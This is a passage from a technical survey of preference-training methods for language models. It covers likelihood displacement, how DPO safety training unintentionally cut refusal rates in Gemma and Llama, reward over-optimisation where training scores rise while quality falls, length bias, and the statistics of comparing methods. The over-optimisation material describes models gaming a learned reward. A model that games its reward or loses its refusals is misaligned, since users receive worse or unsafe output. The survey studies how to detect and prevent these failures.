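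On a fixed dataset, the constant doesn't cancel. Suppose the responses come from the example's reference model, which is right 30% of the time. A policy that can represent any distribution minimises the squared error when it is right 77% of the time, compared with over 99.9% at the RLHF optimum. Part of the training signal goes into a constant that the policy can't reproduce.

These calculations use the formula directly. In practice, UNA rescales the rewards to a common range and applies a normalising function to the implicit reward before matching it to labels of 0 and 1. This avoids the impossible targets. If the normalising function is logistic and the loss is cross-entropy, right answers get the weight $+\beta\,\sigma(-h)$ and wrong ones get $-\beta\,\sigma(h)$. The result is a reasonable classifier of individual responses, but no longer a regression on the RLHF reward. *A Technical Survey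 of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) notes another difficulty, that the implicit reward can become extremely large for a good response that the reference model would almost never write.

Online UNA and RLHF scored within 2.5 points of each other on all seven benchmarks for two models, as expected from their matching updates. However, both methods barely changed the starting models, so almost any two methods would have looked alike. Offline UNA trained on scores beat DPO by larger margins. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, Mistral 7B scored 37.3 with offline UNA and 26.3 with DPO. But offline UNA used the size of each score, which DPO ignores, and six times DPO's learning rate, so the gain can't be credited to the loss alone.

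## Recognising a training run that is going wrong

A preference loss can fall while the model gets worse. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained many models with DPO, IPO and SLiC. Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the share of preference pairs ordered correctly predicted the quality of the generated text. Developers therefore need other measurements, preferably on prompts not used in training.

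| Symptom | Quantity to log | Warning pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood displacement | Log-ratios of preferred and rejected responses, separately | The margin grows while the preferred response becomes less likely |
| Over-optimisation | Training reward, KL divergence and an independent judge's win rate | The reward rises while the win rate falls |
| Length growth | Average length, and win rates with and without length adjustment | Responses get longer but the adjusted win rate does not improve |
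| Loss of diversity | Variety among samples, and entropy of the next-token probabilities | Both keep falling |

### Why the preferred response can become less likely

DPO widens the gap between two responses, and it can do so while both become less likely. Let $s_w$ and $s_l$ be the log-probability gradients of the preferred and rejected responses. A small step on one pair, with learning rate $\eta$ and pair weight $c = \beta\,\sigma(-m)$, changes their log-probabilities by about

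$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) = \eta c\,\big(\|s_w\|^2 - s_w \cdot s_l\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) = \eta c\,\big(s_w \cdot s_l - \|s_l\|^2\big)$$

The difference between these changes is $\eta c\,\|s_w - s_l\|^2$, which is never negative, so the margin grows. But the preferred response becomes less likely whenever the overlap $s_w \cdot s_l$ exceeds $\|s_w\|^2$. This requires the rejected response's gradient to point in a similar direction to the preferred response's gradient and to be larger. Long or unlikely responses tend to have large gradients.

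Suppose the preferred answer is "There are 4 apples left" and the rejected one is "There are 5 apples left". The policy gives "apples" a probability of 0.9 after "4" and 0.6 after "5". A small increase in a token's score raises its log-probability in proportion to one minus its probability, so the preferred answer pushes "apples" up by 0.1 and the rejected answer pushes it down by 0.4. If the network used a single adjustable score for "apples" in both sentences, the net push would be −0.3, and "apples" would become less likely in both answers, though more slowly in the preferred one. Over a long shared ending, such losses can outweigh the gain on "4".

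Displacement can also occur when each answer is a single token. Suppose a model's answer to a yes-or-no question depends on one number $h$. Raising $h$ by 1 adds 1 to the score of "Yes", subtracts 1 from the score of "No" and subtracts 2 from the score of "Never". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" raises $h$, because raising $h$ lowers the score of "Never" more than the score of "No". If the three answers start with probabilities of 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05, raising $h$ by 1 changes them to 0.46, 0.53 and 0.01. "No" is now more likely relative to "Never", but the probability it lost has gone to "Yes".

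Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, observed this in real models. They trained each model with DPO on one prompt at a time, with two one-token answers. Training OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, on average over ten prompts, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Training Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" cut the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the gain went to variants such as lower-case "yes". Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic when they are much worse.

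Their analysis traces the outcome to the vectors the network uses to represent tokens. The update follows the difference between the vectors of the preferred and rejected tokens. When two answers have similar meanings, most of what their vectors share cancels out, and the remaining direction may make an unrelated or opposite answer more likely.

### Safety training that reduced refusals

The same mechanism can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues tried to strengthen refusal in Gemma 2B IT and Llama 3 8B Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt in a training set drawn from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of unsafe requests. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals were preferred over other responses. If both responses had the same label, a reward model chose the preferred one.

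After DPO, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates also fell on test prompts. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so training lowered the probability of one refusal to favour a similar one.

This failure arose from the way the pairs were formed, and the proposed remedy is a data filter. Razin and colleagues score each pair by its centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES):

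$$\mathrm{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

$H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the network's internal states over the tokens of the two responses. The score has the same form as the condition for displacement above, with internal states in place of gradients, and computing it requires only one forward pass over the data. In tests on UltraFeedback, subsets with higher scores produced larger falls in the preferred responses' log-probability, while the edit distance between the two responses did not predict the fall.

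Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised scores raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% of pairs gave similar results, but refusal rates fell again with larger shares. Adding a supervised term on the preferred response also raised refusal rates, though less than filtering did.

Pairs with one refusal and one harmful answer mostly had low scores. A developer who already has a refusal classifier could therefore start by keeping only these pairs.

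### Where the lost probability goes

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) tracked the probabilities of preferred and rejected responses, paraphrases of each and unrelated sentences during offline DPO. All of these probabilities fell, while the tokens that were already most likely under the policy gained probability. The total log-probability of the most likely next tokens, one chosen after each prefix of the preferred response, rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs.

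They call this the squeezing effect. In the toy model from the background section, a negative weight on one response raises each other response's score in proportion to its current probability. Suppose three responses have probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. One step with a weight of −1 on the third response changes the probabilities to 0.956, 0.043 and 0.002. The second response loses about half its probability, even though the step put no weight on it.

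A negative weight on a likely response has the opposite effect. The same step applied to the first response instead gives probabilities of 0.88, 0.11 and 0.01. The damage is therefore greatest when the policy would rarely write the rejected responses, which is common in datasets from other models. Sampling rejected responses from the current policy makes this less common.

Ren and Sutherland tested another remedy, which was to run supervised fine-tuning on both responses in each pair before ordinary DPO, so that the rejected responses start out more likely. Before DPO, this model won 47% of comparisons with a model fine-tuned on preferred responses alone. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. The models were small, with at most 2.8 billion parameters.

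However, a single step does not determine what happens over a whole run. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined which part of each earlier update had made the fully trained model's responses more likely. On prompts like those in the DPO training data, the positive weights were mainly responsible. On prompts from another dataset, the positive weights were mainly responsible early in training, and the negative weights were later.

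Removing the negative weights early in training, when they opposed the final responses, lowered win rates. This suggests that negative updates can be useful even when they seem to work against the result. Gradually shifting emphasis from the positive to the negative weights improved on standard DPO for each model tested.

### Displacement in group-based training

Correct answers can also lose probability in GRPO. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* that this probability sometimes barely rose or even fell during mathematics training. When they reduced the penalty on the wrong-answer tokens that contributed most to the problem, average results improved for models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

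The effect can be more severe when a model uses tools. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, trained Qwen 2.5 models to answer questions with a search engine. In one run, the log-probability of correct responses stayed flat, then fell slowly from about step 60 to step 120 while the reward kept rising. After that, the log-probability fell sharply, gradients grew very large and training collapsed. Entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over possible tokens, rose sharply before the collapse. Response length and the share of valid searches hardly changed, so monitoring them would not have revealed the problem.

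The cause was that GRPO gave every token of a response the same weight. By step 140, about 60% of wrong responses began with a search that retrieved the same documents as a correct response. GRPO penalised those good searches along with the wrong answers that followed.

Deng, Li and colleagues added a penalty that takes effect when a search or answer in a response with a zero or positive advantage loses probability. The penalty gives an extra positive gradient weight to the tokens responsible for the fall. Ordinary GRPO collapsed within 300 steps for all four models, while training with the penalty remained stable. For the 7B base model, the average score on seven question-answering benchmarks rose from 35.0% to 48.0%. The 35.0% comes from the best checkpoint before collapse, so the gain includes the benefit of training for longer. A penalty one twentieth as strong only delayed the collapse,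 from about step 200 to step 220 in the 3B model.

### What to log for displacement

The margin alone cannot reveal displacement. *ACPO* (2026) compares several methods on models that process images and text. Three of them ended with nearly the same margin, about 27, but very different implicit rewards for the preferred response. With standard DPO, that reward was about +2 and the rejected response's was −25. The preferred response was therefore still more likely than at the start of training, but its reward had peaked early and then declined. A log of only the starting and final rewards would not have shown this decline.

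A useful log records both log-ratios throughout training on stored pairs, and also on held-out pairs because *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that displacement occurs on test data too. For group-based methods, the equivalent is to save some correct responses and track their log-probability.

Logging individual pairs gives an earlier warning than logging their average. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3 8B Instruct for four epochs to summarise posts. Of the preferred responses that became less likely in the first epoch, 99.63% became even less likely in each of the next three.

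Their remedy, SquaredPO, changes the gradient weights by dividing each log-ratio in the DPO loss by the corresponding probability ratio. Suppose the log-ratios are −5 for the preferred response and −7 for the rejected one. With $\beta = 0.01$, DPO's margin is only 0.02, so its gradient weight is almost as large as at the start of training. SquaredPO's margin is about 69, so its weight is practically zero. The table shows how often each trained model beat the starting model, as judged by GPT-4.

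| Epochs | DPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO prevented the decline, but neither method improved much on the starting model. Stopping DPO after one epoch would have worked about as well.

### When falling likelihood is harmless

Some fall in the preferred response's likelihood can be a normal part of improvement. Before DPO, developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses. If it has learned their distribution exactly, the average log-ratio of the preferred responses is

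$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

This average log-ratio is zero at the start and can't be positive, so any change to the starting policy lowers it. In the earlier example about Australia's capital, moving from the reference model to the optimum for $\beta = 1$ raises the average reward from 0.80 to 1.53 but lowers the average log-ratio from zero to −0.38.

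Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found this pattern in summarisation. As the likelihood of preferred responses fell, win rates rose and then declined. They conclude that some fall is necessary for improvement under this training procedure. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) trained Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion parameters using three preference losses. The models with the highest likelihood for preferred responses were likewise not the best. Models with higher likelihood recalled facts better, while those with slightly lower likelihood gave more varied responses and did better on new prompts.

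The evidence supports tolerating a moderate fall when many different responses would be good, as in open-ended chat, and an independent judge still reports improvement, but not when few responses are acceptable. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) makes this point about mathematics, where most of the alternatives that could gain probability are wrong. Refusals carry a similar risk, because a harmful answer may replace them. In either case, a developer should sample new responses to see what has become more likely.

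Keeping the likelihood of preferred responses from falling doesn't guarantee a good model either. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), an added supervised term largely prevented the fall, but the model still lost ability on tasks outside the training target.

### Training scores rise while quality falls

Reward over-optimisation occurs when the policy's score on the reward model keeps rising while its true quality stalls or declines. To detect it, a developer needs a second judge that is not used in training, preferably one trained on different data, since reward models trained on the same comparisons can share errors. Having people regularly compare the policy's outputs provides a further check.

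Retraining the reward model on recent responses helps if the policy now produces text unlike the responses the reward model was trained on. But if the original preference labels favoured a superficial feature such as length, more labels of the same kind would repeat the error.

DPO has no separate reward model, yet it shows a similar pattern. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise posts, using three losses and seven values of $\beta$. GPT-4 compared the results with summaries from the dataset. Win rates rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model. They fitted the curve

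$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants. The curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. It had half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, although a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well.

When $\beta$ was small, many runs did best a quarter of the way through the first epoch, so evaluating only at the end of an epoch would have missed their best checkpoints. A developer can save several checkpoints during the first epoch and plot each one's win rate against its KL divergence.

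Changing the gradient weighting helped most in these experiments. A larger $\beta$ kept the policy closer to the reference model, and IPO was less prone to over-optimisation than DPO or SLiC. The 6.9B model trained with IPO showed little or no decline, while the 1B model declined almost immediately with every loss. A $\beta$ that works for a large model may therefore be too small for a small one.

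### Responses get longer

Longer responses are a problem when the policy learns length instead of quality. If the average length and the raw win rate both rise but the length-adjusted win rate does not, the judge is probably rewarding length. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues cite work by Park and colleagues in which responses from DPO-trained models kept getting longer after their quality stopped improving.

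To measure length bias more directly, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues sampled responses to held-out prompts and fitted a linear regression of implicit reward on response length. Length explained more of the variation in implicit reward for smaller models and for runs that stayed close to the reference model. A strong KL constraint therefore doesn't prevent length bias, and may leave the policy relying on the simplest feature that distinguishes preferred from rejected responses.

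A developer should first check whether preferred responses in the data are longer than rejected ones. If they are, the developer can balance the pairs by length or use a loss such as R-DPO or SimPO, which changes how length affects the weights. In the 2.8B model, R-DPO's length penalty raised length-adjusted win rates in some runs, but it did worse than ordinary DPO in runs close to the reference model. It also didn't prevent over-optimisation, so a developer who controls length still needs the independent judge.

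In group-based methods, responses may grow longer because length normalisation penalises long wrong answers less. Logging the lengths of correct and wrong responses separately helps identify this cause, which is likely if mainly the wrong ones are getting longer.

### Responses become too similar

A policy can keep a high average reward while giving nearly the same answer every time. The most direct check is to sample several responses to each of a fixed set of prompts and compare them. Shi, Land and colleagues also count the distinct word sequences across responses to different prompts, correcting for length, which can detect a policy that uses the same phrases for every question.

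They found two signals that take less compute to track, both based on the probabilities of the ten most likely next tokens. The first is the entropy among these tokens, which usually rises as the preferred responses become slightly less likely. If it then starts to fall, that is a sign that other tokens are taking over. The second is the ten tokens' combined probability. When it falls, the policy chooses unlikely tokens more often, and its answers may become confused or switch language. More randomness is therefore not always an improvement. In the search experiments, the entropy surge preceded a collapse.

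Negative weights can reduce or preserve diversity, depending on which responses receive them. *SPS* (2026) attributes the loss of diversity in reinforcement learning to penalties on unlikely tokens, which shift probability towards the dominant ones. Wang, Wang and colleagues found that the negative updates in PPO and GRPO opposed the policy's movement towards its final responses, which may help it keep exploring. Both effects are possible in the toy calculation above, where penalising a rare response concentrates probability and penalising a common one spreads it.

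It therefore makes sense to adjust the weights. Wang, Wang and colleagues tested schedules that vary the strength of the negative updates. One schedule strengthens these updates as more groups become entirely correct, to encourage further exploration. The scheduled versions of PPO and GRPO scored higher than the standard ones in preference training, mathematics and tool use. In the experiment described earlier, which used a reward model, removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation also made responses more varied. A supervised term added to prevent displacement may reduce diversity, since Shi, Land and colleagues found less variety when preferred responses had very high likelihood.

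## Comparing methods by experiment

Formulas can show that two updates differ, but finding out whether the difference matters requires training runs. A fair experiment changes only one of the three steps.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

| Step under test | What varies | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing prompts | The selection rule | Prompt pool, sampling settings, judge, loss, and total responses generated, including discarded ones |
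| Obtaining responses | The source of the responses, or the pairing rule | Prompts, judge, loss, number of updates |
| Weighting gradients | The loss | The stored pairs and their labels or, in online training, the sampling rule and the judge |

In every comparison, the methods must also start from the same model and be evaluated on the same tests. In online training, two policies trained with different losses cannot learn from identical responses, because they generate different text after the first update. The experimenter can only hold constant the rule that produces the responses.

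As an example of the first row, *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared random with active selection in online DPO across several models, datasets, judges and seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices, such as the order of the data). For the second row, *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) kept DPO and changed only the rejected responses in a book-review task. The model's word overlap with the target review (ROUGE-1) was 0.360 when the rejected responses were other users' real reviews and 0.332 when a language model wrote them. But CoPE, another training method in the same test, did slightly better with the synthetic reviews.

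Tuning effort is harder to equalise. Giving every method the same $\beta$ is unfair because $\beta$ multiplies a different quantity in each loss. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) reports a search for the best $\beta$ for each method on Llama 3.1 8B, which found 0.003 for DPO, 1.0 for SimPO and 0.0003 for Cal-DPO. A comparison at $\beta = 0.1$ would have measured mostly how far each method was from its best setting. It is fairer to give each method the same number of trials over a range that suits it, and to widen the range if the best value lies at its edge.

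Methods trained on the same data can use very different amounts of compute. In one comparison of 1.5B models, a GRPO run took 2.8 GPU-hours and a DPO run took 0.33. Developers need results at equal compute if compute is their main constraint, or at equal data if prompts are.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Two runs of the same method with different seeds rarely get the same score. If scores have a standard deviation $s$ across seeds and the true difference between two methods is $\delta$, then the number of runs per method needed for an 80% chance of detecting it, at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly

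$$n \approx \frac{16\, s^2}{\delta^2}$$

With a standard deviation of 2 points, detecting a 4-point difference takes about 5 runs per method, a 2-point difference about 16, and a 1-point difference about 64. The first figure is slightly higher than the formula gives because the formula underestimates the number of runs required when samples are small.

Testing many variants at once makes this worse. If 19 variants were all exactly as good as DPO, and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would pass at the 5% level would still be 62%. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which here lowers it to 0.0026. Detecting a 1-point difference at that threshold takes nearly 120 runs per method.

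A difference below the threshold may still be real. To show that two methods are practically equal, an experimenter has to choose a margin in advance, such as one point, and collect enough runs for the whole confidence interval of the difference to fall within it.

The choice of statistical test also affects how many seeds are needed. *ADPO* (2025) compares a variant with DPO over ten seeds using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between paired runs. The smallest possible p-value is 0.002 with ten pairs but 0.0625 with five, so five pairs could not reach the 5% level however large the gain.

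### Rankings that change with model size

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Xiaoyi Li trained Qwen 2.5 Instruct models of four sizes on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All methods shared the same code, optimiser and learning rate. The preference pairs came from the models' own answers to the training problems. Supervised fine-tuning used the dataset's reference solutions, so it differs from DPO in its training responses as well as its gradient weighting.

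| Accuracy on GSM8K (%) | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| GRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – |

SimPO ranked last at the three smaller sizes and first at 7B, while supervised fine-tuning fell from first among the offline methods at 1.5B to last at 7B. Li concludes that results at 3B or below do not predict results at 7B. The 7B runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. Li compared LoRA with full training at 3B and found nearly the same scores, so LoRA probably did not cause the reversal.

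Answer formatting explains much of the reversal at 7B. These scores use strict grading, which counts an answer only if it appears in the expected format. The 3B starting model scored 10.7% under strict grading but 62.9% under lenient grading, which accepts other formats. Its lenient score fell to between 41% and 44% after training with each of the three methods for which Li reports one. At 7B, lenient grading gives DPO 85.0%, IPO 83.1%, KTO 82.5%, SimPO 81.0% and supervised fine-tuning 80.3%, which puts SimPO fourth of five instead of first. Li also attributes the reversal at 7B to formatting, but the recommendation to prefer SimPO at that size is based on the strict scores.

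SimPO's settings were also unusual. Li used $\beta = 0.1$ and a minimum lead of $\gamma = 0.5$. To meet that minimum, the preferred response must lead by $\gamma/\beta = 5$ in average log-probability per token, so its typical token must be about 150 times as likely as that of the rejected response. No realistic policy reaches this lead, so the gradient weight hardly shrinks as the policy learns a pair. Gorbatovski and colleagues used $\gamma/\beta = 0.5$ for the 8B model, as Meng and colleagues recommend. Li's result is therefore evidence against this setting, but only weak evidence against SimPO in general.

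The study also found a problem that could affect other experiments. The component that shuffled the training data ignored the seed, so runs meant as independent repeats were identical. After fixing this, Li repeated the 1.5B runs with three seeds each, and some of the 3B runs. Two DPO runs at 3B that differed only in their seed scored 16.5% and 12.4%. The 7B results predate the fix and amount to one run per method. At that size, SimPO leads DPO by 2.0 points on the strict score, on a test of 1,319 problems where each score has a standard error of about one point.

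The methods hardly differed on tests other than GSM8K. At 1.5B, five of them scored within 0.54 points of each other on MATH, a harder mathematics test, and averages over three general reasoning tests spanned 0.47 points. All the training problems came from GSM8K, so the choice of method mattered only on the test that resembled the training data.

### Twenty variants of DPO

Li also trained the 1.5B model with DPO and 19 variants, using five seeds for each. After Bonferroni correction, only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, and it was 11.5 points worse. Li therefore advises practitioners to use ordinary DPO.

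The other variants may still differ from DPO. ORPO averaged 53.9% and DPO 49.8%, a gap of 4.1 points with a p-value of 0.013, which is significant in an uncorrected test but misses the corrected threshold. The uncorrected 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 1 to 7 points. The corrected interval runs from about −2 to +10, so ORPO could be no better than DPO in this setting or much better.

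The paper states that five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference. But the spread in its results is about 2 points for many variants, which puts that chance nearer 10%. With that spread, five seeds can reliably detect differences of about 4 points without the correction and 7 with it. For twelve of the twenty variants, all five runs ended with exactly the same training loss, which points to the shuffling bug. Yet the paper reports a spread in accuracy for each of those variants. If some of the runs were copies, the study has fewer independent measurements than it appears to.

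Li's estimate that the choice of loss function changes scores by about one point also looks too low. At 1.5B parameters, the gap between the highest and lowest scores among DPO, IPO and KTO grew from 1.2 points before the fix to 3.2 points after it. The twenty variants range from 4 points above DPO to 11.5 below.

Li found no family of modifications that did consistently well, but did not try grouping the variants by their gradient weights. Four of the six highest-scoring variants (ORPO, DPOP, Cal-DPO and CPO) can raise the preferred response's probability by more than DPO's equal and opposite weights do. This could explain their high scores in mathematics, where likelihood displacement usually moves probability to wrong answers. But the pattern was found after seeing the results, so it may be due to chance. A proper test would add a term with this effect to DPO, change nothing else, and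 use far more seeds.

GSM8K also doesn't test most of what preference training is used for. A program can check each answer, so the results are little evidence of how well a loss works when human labels are inconsistent or a judge favors long answers. Several of the twenty variants were designed for those problems.

### Pairwise and pointwise losses

Gorbatovski and colleagues compared eight offline losses on chat data, after removing two of the usual differences between them. ORPO and a related method, ASFT, usually combine supervised fine-tuning and preference training in one stage, so the researchers gave every method a separate supervised stage first. They also added a $\beta$ to the two losses that lacked one. For each method, they then searched over at least six values of $\beta$ and, in most cases, several learning rates. The experiments took about 651 GPU-days.

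Adding a separate supervised fine-tuning stage by itself raised ORPO's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 14.8% to 24.1% on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 23.4% for DPO. Comparing one-stage ORPO with two-stage DPO would have made a difference caused by the training schedule look like an effect of the loss.

After tuning, a gap remained between two groups of methods. Pairwise losses (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) depend only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Pointwise losses (APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT) give each response its own target. With the 8B model, the pairwise methods scored between 26.8% and 28.3% on AlpacaEval 2, and the pointwise ones between 20.8% and 23.2%. On Mistral 7B, every pairwise method beat every pointwise one on all three measures. With Llama 3.2 3B, the groups differed by only half a point on AlpacaEval 2, and on an easy summarisation task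 they scored about the same.

There are 70 ways to divide eight methods into two groups of four, so a perfect separation has a p-value of 1/70, or 0.014, the smallest this test can give. The 8B results separated the groups perfectly on all four measures. The grouping therefore fits the ranking, but the groups also differ in other respects. Cal-DPO, for instance, counts as pointwise although its loss contains DPO's pairwise term. A wider search over learning rates could also have moved the gap between the groups in either direction, because at 8B, DPO and IPO did best at the highest rate in the grid, while APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO did best at the lowest.

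Better evidence comes from pairs of losses that use the same score and differ only in whether they compare the responses. ORPO and ASFT, which both use the log-odds of a response, scored 28.3% and 20.8% on AlpacaEval 2 with the 8B model. Gorbatovski and colleagues built two more such pairs and tested all three pairs on mathematics, without a judge model.

| Score used in the loss | 7B, pairwise | 7B, pointwise | 14B, pairwise | 14B, pointwise |
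|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds (ORPO and ASFT) | 29.7 | 29.0 | 32.8 | 30.8 |
| AlphaPO's score | 29.5 | 29.2 | 31.6 | 29.2 |
| Forward-KL score | 26.7 | 26.4 | 28.4 | 27.5 |

The numbers are average accuracies over six tests with Qwen 2.5 models. The pairwise version scores higher in all six comparisons, though two of the three differences at 7B are too small to mean much.

The two kinds of loss can assign different weights to the same pair of scores. If the preferred response scores 3 and the rejected one scores 1, a logistic pairwise loss with $\beta = 1$ pushes the scores apart with weights of +0.12 and −0.12. The weights are the same for scores of −1 and −3. ASFT's weights are +0.05 and −0.73 for the first pair, and +0.73 and −0.05 for the second, because it pushes the preferred score above zero and the rejected score below zero even when their order is already correct.

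Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste capacity in this way. A small model on a hard task has no capacity to spare under either loss, and a model on an easy task has plenty, so the gap should appear only between these extremes. A toy experiment with very small networks supported the idea. But unless someone measures difficulty beforehand, many cases could count as in between, so a convincing test would predict where the gap appears before running the experiment. The evidence for the advantage is stronger than the evidence for this explanation. Gorbatovski and colleagues note that both apply to fixed datasets.

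### Adding and removing components

Another way to compare losses is to test their components. Zhao and colleagues added their seven components, described earlier, to DPO on Llama 3 8B Instruct. The table gives the change in AlpacaEval 2 win rate, averaged over two judge models and over the raw and length-adjusted versions.

| Component | Added to DPO | Added to DPO with length normalisation |
|---|---|---|
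| Length normalisation | +1.8 | – |
| Mixed reference policy | 0.0 | +1.6 |
| Scaling by example | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| Rejection sampling | +0.1 | −0.9 |
| Required lead | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| Squared loss, as in IPO | −1.2 | – |
| Supervised term | – | −2.3 |

The mixed reference policy, which blends the usual reference model with SimPO's constant lead, did not improve plain DPO but helped once length normalisation was added, a benefit that testing each component alone would have missed. Zhao and colleagues combined length normalisation, the mixed reference and per-example scaling into RainbowPO. With an adjustment to the warm-up at the start of training, it reached a length-adjusted win rate of 51.7%. Removing length normalisation lowered the win rate by 6.0 points, removing scaling by 3.1 and removing the mixed reference by 1.1. Under the second judge, however, the model scored slightly higher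 without the mixed reference.

Most of the smaller effects are within the noise, since each length-adjusted win rate has a standard error of about 0.8 points. Zhao and colleagues also chose settings by their scores on AlpacaEval 2, the same benchmark they used to report results. If ten settings were equally good and their errors independent, the highest score would be about 1.2 points too high on average. Further tuning of plain DPO raised its length-adjusted win rate from 41.9% to 43.7%, about the same as the average gain from the most useful component.

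The result of a comparison also depends on training length. RainbowPO and SimPO scored almost the same after one epoch (48.1% and 48.0%), but RainbowPO was ahead after three (51.7% and 48.4%).

In these experiments, the ranking of methods in one setting predicts little about their ranking in another. The table gives the difference from DPO in percentage points.

| Study | Model and test | ORPO | SimPO |
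|---|---|---|---|
| *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* | Qwen 2.5 1.5B, GSM8K | +4.1 | −11.5 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | +1.4 | +0.8 |
| Zhao and colleagues, one epoch | Llama 3 8B Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | −15.0 | +10.0 |

The differences between losses were smallest in the study that did the most to equalise training stages and tuning, as we would expect if much of the variation came from how well each experiment suited each loss.

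### Evidence for particular algorithms

Some comparisons do find that certain algorithms perform better than others. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) tested seventeen algorithms in over 3,500 runs on summarisation and on helpful and harmless dialogue. Each algorithm got the same tuning budget, with three values for each of three settings. IPO, DPO, GRPO, REINFORCE with a baseline, and training on the best of several samples did consistently well. PPO was not among the consistently strong algorithms.

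The study's version of DPO sampled new responses during training, so its good result does not carry over to DPO on a fixed dataset. The order within the leading group is also uncertain. The judge model was right an estimated 70% of the time. If its errors were random, a true win rate of 60% would be measured as 54%, which is only 4 points above an even split, and the standard error with 200 prompts is 3.5 points. All the policies had 2 billion parameters.

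An earlier study by Ivison and colleagues (2024) reached a different conclusion about PPO than Spangher and colleagues did. It varied the preference data, the algorithm, the reward model and the training prompts in turn. Better data helped most, followed by using PPO instead of DPO, then a better reward model, then extra prompts. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because PPO samples new responses and standard DPO does not. Ivison and colleagues' comparison of algorithms therefore changed both response sampling and gradient weighting, whereas Spangher and colleagues gave DPO new responses too.

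Djuhera and colleagues measured the effect of data by fixing DPO's training settings and changing only the preference dataset. Across 14 tests, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 50.1% before preference training. The best of five public datasets raised this to 54.0%, and the worst to 50.2%. The dataset with the lowest average, a collection of programming pairs, gave the best result on the programming test HumanEval, at 70.7% compared with 59.2% for HelpSteer, a general dataset. The five datasets differ in prompts, responses, labels and size, so the experiment shows that the choice of dataset matters but not which of these differences is responsible.

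A new loss can also beat DPO by a margin that chance does not explain. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports gains of 3.9 to 4.6 points over DPO with binary labels. The standard deviations across three seeds were 0.3 to 0.5 points, and the paper corrected for multiple tests. The new method was ahead on all seven base models, on both a familiar and an unfamiliar reasoning task. It is unclear whether the loss itself caused the gains, because graded utilities carry information that binary labels lack.

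### Reading a paper that reports a gain

*ξ-DPO* (2026) is a typical case. It proposes a new loss and reports a 12.0% relative improvement in win rate over AlphaDPO, another DPO variant, on Mistral Instruct. It also beat the best SimPO result from several rounds of tuning, but did slightly worse than AlphaDPO on one version of Llama 3 Instruct. A reader can check such a claim in this order:

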